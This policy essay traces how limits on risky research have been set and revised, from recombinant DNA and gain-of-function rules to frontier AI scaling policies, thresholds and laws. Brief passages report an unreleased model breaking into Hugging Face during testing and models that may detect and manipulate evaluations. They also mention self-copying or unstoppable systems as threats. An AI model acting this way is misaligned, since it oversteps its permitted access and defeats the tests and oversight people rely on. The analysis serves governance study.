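The 1976 risk estimates were largely guesses, so researchers began testing them. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, could not plausibly become an epidemic pathogen. The NIH also paid for an experiment in which scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into these bacteria and exposed mice to them. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

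This was a good test because scientists would have had a strong reason to tighten the rules if the mice had readily become infected.

In December 1978, the government lowered containment requirements for many experiments and exempted some altogether. The revised guidelines also allowed the NIH director to make further changes after public notice, a comment period and advice from the committee, if the director found that a change posed no significant risk to health or the environment. By the early 1980s, most work with E. coli K-12 needed only the lowest level of containment. When two scientists proposed in 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary, the advisory committee kept them compulsory but relaxed them further.

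Because the guidelines had levels, officials could relax them in small steps. They could lower the precautions for one type of experiment without changing the rest, and stop if something went wrong. The 14-day limit on embryo culture has no intermediate level, although the HFEA's proposal for case-by-case approval past day 14 would add one.

The evidence was strongest for K-12, and scientists extended the relaxation to other organisms partly by analogy. The historian Susan Wright has argued that a narrow finding about epidemics was treated as a general finding of safety, so hazards to laboratory workers received less attention.

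#### Who got to ask the question

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Ben Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that by treating the issue as one of laboratory safety, scientists had also decided which concerns the public could raise.

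The criticism is fair, particularly since the people deciding whether to resume the research wanted to do it themselves. The NIH had a similar conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated the research. But experiments could help answer the narrow question. A meeting that also had to settle whether people should ever redesign human beings would probably not have produced usable rules in four days.

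A review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also gives some evidence of what non-scientists would have decided. In 1976, the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, studied them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra local safeguards. Its conclusion was close to the scientists', but the city's residents had much more reason to trust it.

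The guidelines have lasted for half a century, and the NIH now wants to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy covering all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk research. The current guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic DNA, so whether they cover an organism depends on how a scientist made it. The draft would also cover natural germs that cause human disease, according to the NIH's table of changes (2026). Recombinant DNA was a sensible proxy for unknown danger in 1976, but it became a poor one as scientists learned that much of the research using it was harmless.

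### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a germ or toxin in ways that may make it more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Scientists do it to learn which natural viruses could become dangerous and to prepare vaccines. In 2011, the public learned that two teams had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

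The US government has changed its limits on this research repeatedly since then.

| Date | Limit on federally funded research | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause on certain experiments with flu, SARS and MERS viruses | A review process replaced it |
| December 2017 | Health department reviews risky projects before funding them | Officials wrote a broader policy to replace it |
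| May 2024 | Wider oversight, due to begin on 6 May 2025 | The White House ordered a revision or replacement on 5 May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Suspension of "dangerous" gain-of-function research | Lasts until agencies set up a new system |
| July 2026 | Ban on "dangerous" research and review of borderline projects | Officials must review it at least every four years |

The 2014 pause began after a series of accidents in federal laboratories. It was well planned in some respects, because it named three groups of viruses and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. A federal advisory board studied the issue, and the NIH commissioned a separate analysis of the risks and benefits. The work took just over three years.

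Under the resulting process, a health department committee reviewed proposals that researchers could "reasonably" expect to create a more dangerous pandemic germ. Funding agencies made that judgement, and the committee saw only the projects they sent it. It had received only a handful by 2023, and the department did not publish the reviewers' names, so outsiders could not tell whether dangerous research was rare or agencies were failing to refer it.

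The 2024 policy would have brought more research under review. The NIH published instructions for carrying it out in January 2025. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) explained these instructions to university administrators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared for the new requirements when President Trump issued an executive order the day before the requirements were due to start.

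The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, and they took 441. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist and critic of gain-of-function research who had advised the NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that officials had no practical reason to miss the deadline. Meanwhile, the NIH told researchers in its *Implementation Update* (2025) which projects it would terminate or suspend.

#### The 2026 policy

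The United States Government (2026) now prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct germ. Research that "could potentially" produce such an outcome may receive funding only after an independent body recommends it.

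Scientists therefore have to tell a substantial risk from a potential one before doing the experiment. Under the policy, "potential" excludes results experts consider highly unlikely, but there is no figure for "substantial". Two careful reviewers could easily classify the same project differently. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

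It is also unclear whether a project's benefits can exempt it from the ban. The policy states that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but a footnote calls for weighing the value of medical countermeasures against the possible harm. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from ASM, a society of microbiologists, that shutting down the broad categories of research in the policy would impede the country's response to future outbreaks.

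The lead scientist on each project first judges whether the rules cover the work and must confirm that judgement in writing. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists say their work is not covered, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. These checks are stronger than those in the 2017 process. The body must also report its recommendations publicly every year.

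The ban still covers only federally funded research, and extending it to all private work would require legislation. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even if it produces a design for a dangerous organism. However, the rules apply if a federally funded scientist proposes to make the organism.

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

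#### Why the limit keeps changing

The policy was short-lived partly because an administration can replace an executive policy without a vote in Congress. The dispute over whether the Covid-19 pandemic began in a laboratory also gave politicians a strong reason to intervene. But Presidents could have rewritten the recombinant DNA guidelines too, and those lasted much longer.

A more important difference is that experience does little to settle the argument about gain-of-function research. If the research had a hypothetical 1 in 500 chance of starting a pandemic each year, there would still be a 98% chance of getting through ten years without one. Supporters could cite a decade without a pandemic as evidence of safety, and critics could reply that such a decade was likely even if the risk was unacceptable. A laboratory can test whether a weakened strain survives in a mouse, but it can't safely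 test whether an enhanced flu virus would cause a pandemic.

The benefits are also hard to measure. If a vaccine works, scientists may disagree about whether developing it required an enhanced virus. That disagreement may persist after years of research, and a new government can choose the side it prefers.

Better procedure would still help. Published decisions would show what reviewers allowed and what they refused, and a few worked examples could make later decisions more consistent. The four-year review in the 2026 policy might prevent some sudden changes, but it does not require the government to wait four years, and the next President could order another replacement at any time.

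### Comparing the three procedures

| | Mitochondrial donation | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Repeated expert reviews and a separate ethical review | Experiments and expert meetings, largely organised by the field and its funder | A commissioned study, but little evidence that could settle the dispute |
| Named decision-maker | Parliament for the exception, the HFEA for each patient | The NIH director, with a public advisory committee | Different bodies under successive policies |
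| Narrow exception | Two techniques for serious mitochondrial disease | Separate changes for each type of experiment | A disputed boundary between banned and permitted work |
| Follow-up | Children's health and mitochondrial DNA, if families agree | Laboratory tests and experience at each level of containment | Few published decisions to learn from |

Mitochondrial donation had the best procedure, but it was also the easiest of the three to manage. One clinic treated a small number of women who had accepted the risk, and the effects on their children could be measured. The British procedure might have worked less well for a technique that thousands of laboratories could use.

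The recombinant DNA guidelines had less independent oversight and still adapted well, so a limit can survive without meeting every condition. It helped that scientists could start experiments under strict precautions and use the results to decide whether to relax them. Gain-of-function research has had expert advisers and official reviewers since 2017, but neither group could devise a safe experiment to show how likely a catastrophe was.

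## How frontier AI thresholds are set and what holds them in place

Companies that build frontier AI models, like the officials who review gain-of-function research, have to judge how much harm something could do without letting that harm happen. Since 2023, most of the leading companies have relied on if-then commitments. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on these commitments, because they require little until such models exist.

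The nonprofit METR and Anthropic worked out the approach in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. According to Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Later that year, Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment set out the general form of the approach. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026.

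### From a threat to a decision

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and what they would need the AI for. One threat model in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns a team that wants to make a new biological weapon. The team has millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, but none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design the weapon. A model becomes dangerous when it can do the specialist's part of the work, so the developer sets the capability threshold at that point.

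The developer then has to find out whether its model can do that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, describes simulating an attack and comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. Suppose 3 of 30 novices succeed without the model and 7 of 30 succeed with it. The model seems to have more than doubled the success rate, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The developer must either run a bigger trial, which is slow and expensive, or make a judgement from the results it has.

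OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sorts safeguards by the stage at which they start. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. When its own staff use a model, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Once outsiders can use the model, the company also has to guard against large-scale misuse.

Precautions that a company takes only at release can come too late. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

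The last step is deciding whether to go ahead, which at Anthropic falls to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they rely heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic adds beyond what other developers' systems already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees.

Any such design places a burden on a company when it finds that its own model has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this problem in earlier versions of its policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

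### The thresholds at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI last revised the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
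| Biological and chemical weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make known weapons, or replace scarce experts in making new ones | High: it helps novices make known weapons. Critical: it helps experts make highly dangerous new ones | It helps people with low to moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: it removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale. Critical: it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself | It helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm |
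| Automated AI research | It can replace the company's whole research staff, or AI progress doubles | High: it is worth a capable mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: it can improve itself with research fully automated | It substantially speeds up AI progress, or can do all the work of a research team |

#### Weapons

Anthropic promises similar safeguards for its two weapons thresholds. For known weapons, it promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, controls on which users can get exemptions, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model's weights. For new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and it promises to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

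In a separate column of the same table, which gives recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says the threshold for new weapons would probably call for roughly RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop even governments from stealing the weights. But it does not promise to reach that level on its own. Someone who read only the threshold and the recommendation would think Anthropic had promised more than it has.

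#### Cyberattack

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the Critical level, the company's highest cyber threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at this level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

Anthropic's policy would not have required anything of a model with the same ability, unless the model also reached one of the policy's other thresholds. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions of the policy listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, but never as a formal category, and that Anthropic removed the references in February 2026 without explanation. They suggest that the company may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic can still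 take precautions outside the policy, but outsiders then have no published commitment to hold it to.

#### Automated research

Anthropic treats this threshold as reached in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). In the second, a "dramatic acceleration", AI capabilities improve at twice the old rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to bring still faster progress.

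Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the usual annual increase, because progress compounds. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit. Their effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. To double the rate, they would have to fit two years of progress into one, an increase of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

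The baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI would be supplying half the progress (since 3 × 3 = 9), but the overall rate would not have changed. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count this as crossing the threshold. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate gives less reason to expect that. But under this interpretation, a company could hand over much of its research to AI without crossing the threshold.

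Anthropic appears to be handing over a good deal of its AI research and development to Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models. It also measures who does the work, while the threshold mostly concerns how fast the work goes.

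### What follows, and who can change it

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. The 2025 version also called for a halt to further development at the Critical cyber level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The highest level therefore sets conditions rather than a ban, and OpenAI prepared Astra for release with stronger protections. Constantin reports that, under one of the new requirements, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, on its most capable models. This adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

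Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to graded levels of security for model weights. It also expects a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before a model that has reached a threshold goes on general release.

Each company has left itself a way to do less if its competitors do less. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, admit publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that overall risk will not rise much. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

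Anthropic commits to less by default and lists the circumstances in which it would do more. If it has a model over the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, and Anthropic cites that situation as its reason for writing the policy this way. In cases the two promises don't cover, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

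Anthropic also concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. In Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade agreements, an escape clause restrained governments when using it meant accepting a penalty and someone could verify that they had done so. A company that invokes a competitor's behaviour risks embarrassment, but no outsider has to agree with its claim about the competitor.

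The revision rules are even looser. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. These rules do not restrict the grounds for a change or impose a waiting period like the one Kydland and Prescott recommended. The trust can block a decision made under the policy if it relies mainly on marginal risk, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the rule that gives it this power.

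Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might. A company needs to be able to correct a badly drawn threshold, and Anthropic admits that the one for automated research has "proven difficult to operationalize". But it can also use the same procedure to drop a promise.

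### Prohibitions without conditions

Some people want limits that apply no matter what safeguards are in place. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, with strong means of enforcement. They left the list to governments but suggested examples, including putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without human control or that people cannot shut down.

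An if-then commitment would let a company build a model that can help make a biological weapon, as long as users cannot get that help. Under a prohibition, a company that can't show its model is within the limit would have to stop. Supporters of prohibitions can argue that safeguards fail, and that companies under competitive pressure will persuade themselves that theirs are good enough. Anthropic says it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

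The examples differ in how easy they are to enforce. A government doesn't need to measure an AI system's capabilities to forbid officers to delegate a launch decision to it. Like the ban on placing an embryo model in a uterus, this rule forbids an act. But a ban on models capable of copying themselves depends on capability tests, so it has the same measurement problems as an if-then commitment.

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, there is no sign of the agreement. Companies have been proposing milder measures. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, called for a mechanism to align national and international standards, along with common measurements and incident reports, none of which would require governments to prohibit anything.

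### The laws and agreements behind the companies' promises

Until 2025, the pressure on a company to follow its framework came mainly from its own staff and the risk to its reputation. Governments have since added several instruments with different functions.

| Instrument | Must a company follow its own framework? | What limits changes to the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The company must publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
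| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Publication and a justification, much as in California |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it has signed | The company must explain changes to the EU's AI Office |
| White House accord | Only voluntarily | Nothing |
| US export controls | No; officials act against a model directly | Nothing |

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is the clearest attempt to turn a company's promise into a legal duty. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write and publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*,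 2025). Breaches can lead to civil penalties (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53*, 2025).

California lets companies set their own thresholds. A State Assembly analysis called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A company could legally raise a threshold or drop a safeguard if it published its reasons within 30 days, but it could not claim to observe a threshold while ignoring it.

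Even legal enforcement depends on which document the law applies to. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, as Williams and Freund point out, and calls the RSP voluntary. If the two differ, California can enforce the compliance framework but may not be able to enforce the RSP's more ambitious promises.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends leaving the design to companies, because they have much of the expertise and a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules. On this view, the law produces evidence that lawmakers can use later. California may already be moving beyond this approach. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in November.

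The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's SB 53 by barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and a newer one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

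The EU's code of practice comes closest to a legal barrier. It sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for models that pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk acceptable by that standard. They must give the AI Office their risk framework and explain any changes to it. Companies still choose the standard, but a regulator can question their choice, and the duties in the AI Act apply even to companies that refuse to sign.

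The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises and sudden orders. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it in a post as an agreement to establish standards and best practices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. Auditors could make it harder for a company to ignore its framework quietly, but the accord gives nobody the power to punish a company that does.

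On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes this and other interventions as a de facto licensing system, although an executive order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government showed that it can stop a model even if the company's own policy allows it. But a developer can't prepare for a limit that officials haven't announced, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying it consistently.

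### When a model passes every test

All these instruments depend on someone being able to tell when a model has reached a threshold. For several years this was fairly easy, because models failed tests that were simpler than the dangerous task. Such a failure sets what testers call an upper bound on what the model can do.

A test for dangerous capabilities stops providing a useful warning when nearly every model passes it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous and that all 20 pass. At first, only 8 of the 80 harmless models also pass. A pass is then a serious warning, since 20 of the 28 models that pass (71%) are dangerous, and any model that fails is harmless. A few years later, 76 of the 80 harmless models pass. A model that fails is still certain to be harmless, but only 4 in 100 now fail. A model that passes has a 21% chance of being dangerous (20 in 96), compared with 20%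 before the test.

The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this undermines companies' justifications for releasing models, which rely partly on upper bounds on capability. It suggests testing models on unsolved problems, which are harder to exhaust. But a model that fails to prove an open theorem may still be able to help a novice in a laboratory.

Anthropic had run into the problem by February 2026. Anthropic (2026) determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the threshold then in force for automated research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have had to do in some form if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a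 sensible response to uncertainty, because the company could take a precaution without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Harder tests may not be enough either, because Anthropic expects that models may increasingly be able to detect when they are being tested and manipulate the results. The remaining evidence is also difficult to interpret and share. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with unusual access to the company found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative because it said the material could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, but readers can't check how the evidence led to those conclusions.

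### Counting operations

Computing power seems to avoid these difficulties. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the model's behavior can't conceal it. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, this gives 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold of 10^26.

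Legislators chose 10^26 training operations as a proxy for capability, not as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. They assumed that the most capable models would take the most computing power to train.

In December 2026, Anthropic published strong evidence against that assumption. Most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that many recent gains came from better algorithms and not just more computing power. The figure includes training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. California also counts that later training, so the figure can be compared with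 its threshold.

SB 53 may still cover Anthropic as a company, because a developer falls under the law once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold, and Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models. But the duties to report on a particular model don't apply to models below the threshold. A rival as efficient as Anthropic that never crossed the threshold would not be covered at all. McCandlish also said that relying on this number alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation.

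A different method can produce much the same thing without crossing a line defined by the original method, as with embryo models that start from stem cells. Developers can do this unintentionally. If a better algorithm halves the operations needed for a given capability, the model in the example above would need only 4.5 × 10^25 operations to be equally capable.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the line for large developers to 10^25, the level at which the EU already presumes that a model poses systemic risks. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would burden it more than its rivals, but the new number would go out of date in the same way. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to review the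 definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The department can recommend a new number, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

The consequences are worse for international plans that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN explains that one such plan assumed companies could safely publish their algorithms because governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less computing power than people thought, more unmonitored clusters could train one.

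Compute is still useful for deciding which developers should have to report, since a regulator needs a quick way to exclude small companies and university laboratories. But it is a poor trigger for safeguards because it is least reliable when algorithms are improving fast.

#### Measuring loss instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a closer proxy for capability than a count of operations. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers often express this as perplexity. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Loss falls when an algorithm improves, even if the number of operations stays the same.

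Pachocki suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply by Anthropic's chief science officer, each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. This is an if-then commitment that uses a number where most frameworks use a phrase such as "significantly help".

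In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR researchers Cotra and Denain examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

It also misses much of what makes models more capable. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although models became far more useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining and doesn't affect the loss. Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently and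 train on different data.

A limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also develop better training methods while the limit was in place, then move quickly once it was lifted. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, and it would need them, because a company could stop pretraining at the limit and keep making the same model more capable.

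## How AI companies have changed their thresholds, and what happened when one was met

Pachocki's limits on loss are only a proposal. AI companies' existing limits are at most about three years old, and the companies have rewritten them several times. Anthropic has published the fullest record of its changes. It has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, and in November 2026 it decided that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

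### Eight revisions

The change log in Anthropic's current policy describes each revision and often gives a reason. The table groups the main changes by their effect, which sometimes differs from the company's description. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of safeguards. Anthropic put ASL-3 in place in May 2025.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified or reorganised |
|---|---|---|---|
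| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Replication becomes a checkpoint; fixed tests and buffers go; full assessments come less often | ASLs now describe safeguards only, not models |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold split in two |
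| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security excludes sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, which also cover some unreleased models | No promise to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation | Company plans separated from advice to the industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | None | Automated-research threshold reworded; Anthropic may still consider a pause in cases the policy doesn't list |
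| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees can request an outside review and must approve the reviewer | None | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Biological threshold covers smaller catastrophes | Biological threshold requires a more capable model | Rules on updates between risk reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Fewer staff must receive the full risk reports | Automated-research threshold reworded again |

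In 2023, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model capable of autonomous replication, meaning it could copy itself and keep running without human help. The 2024 revision turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more testing and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not have to apply them. The company explained that it had set the original threshold partly so that it would have one while it worked out what the dangers were. It had since concluded that replication at the levels it had considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. That is a reasonable ground for a change, and Anthropic stated it openly. Still, the Global Call for AI Red Lines suggested that governments ban self-copying outright.

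The same revision removed several rules about testing. Anthropic no longer had to use tests fixed in advance or keep a sixfold buffer between its models and the danger level, but it had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from each threshold. The revision also allowed six months' worth of improvements between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. A positive case can be more demanding than a fixed test, but the company both writes and judges it.

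In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. Its stated reason was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In 2023, a critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied by citing the promise, which he called "a commitment to develop conditions that will halt scaling after ASL-3". Anthropic activated ASL-3 within two months of dropping the promise.

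Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that the standard took effect. The standard already didn't cover theft by the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. From 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders because, Anthropic said, the main biological threat came from users tricking the model rather than employees stealing it. Karnofsky later questioned the broader standard for another reason, because he thought stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. The published reason may be correct, but the company also had a deadline to meet.

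### The end of the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it could not build the safeguards in time, it would pause. Version 3.0 dropped this promise, though the safeguards already in place remained. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if its competitors had none, but now commits to less by default.

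Anthropic also dropped a lower threshold for automated research, which applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had promised an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of any such model. By the time it dropped the threshold, it was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it.

#### Karnofsky's case

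Karnofsky had argued for the change inside Anthropic for about a year. He thought the old policy had started to hinder efforts to reduce risk. He did not think current models already posed a high risk.

He credited it with one success. Making models hard to trick into helping with weapons was difficult but possible, and it needed help from people across the company who had other priorities. They helped because Anthropic had publicly declared the goal.

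The goals for the next levels did not work this way. People at Anthropic understood them to include protecting the model's weights from hackers working for governments, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of weight security "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to meet the goals in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or cutting back so far that the effect would be much the same. Staff no longer felt the urgency they had felt about ASL-3. They could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

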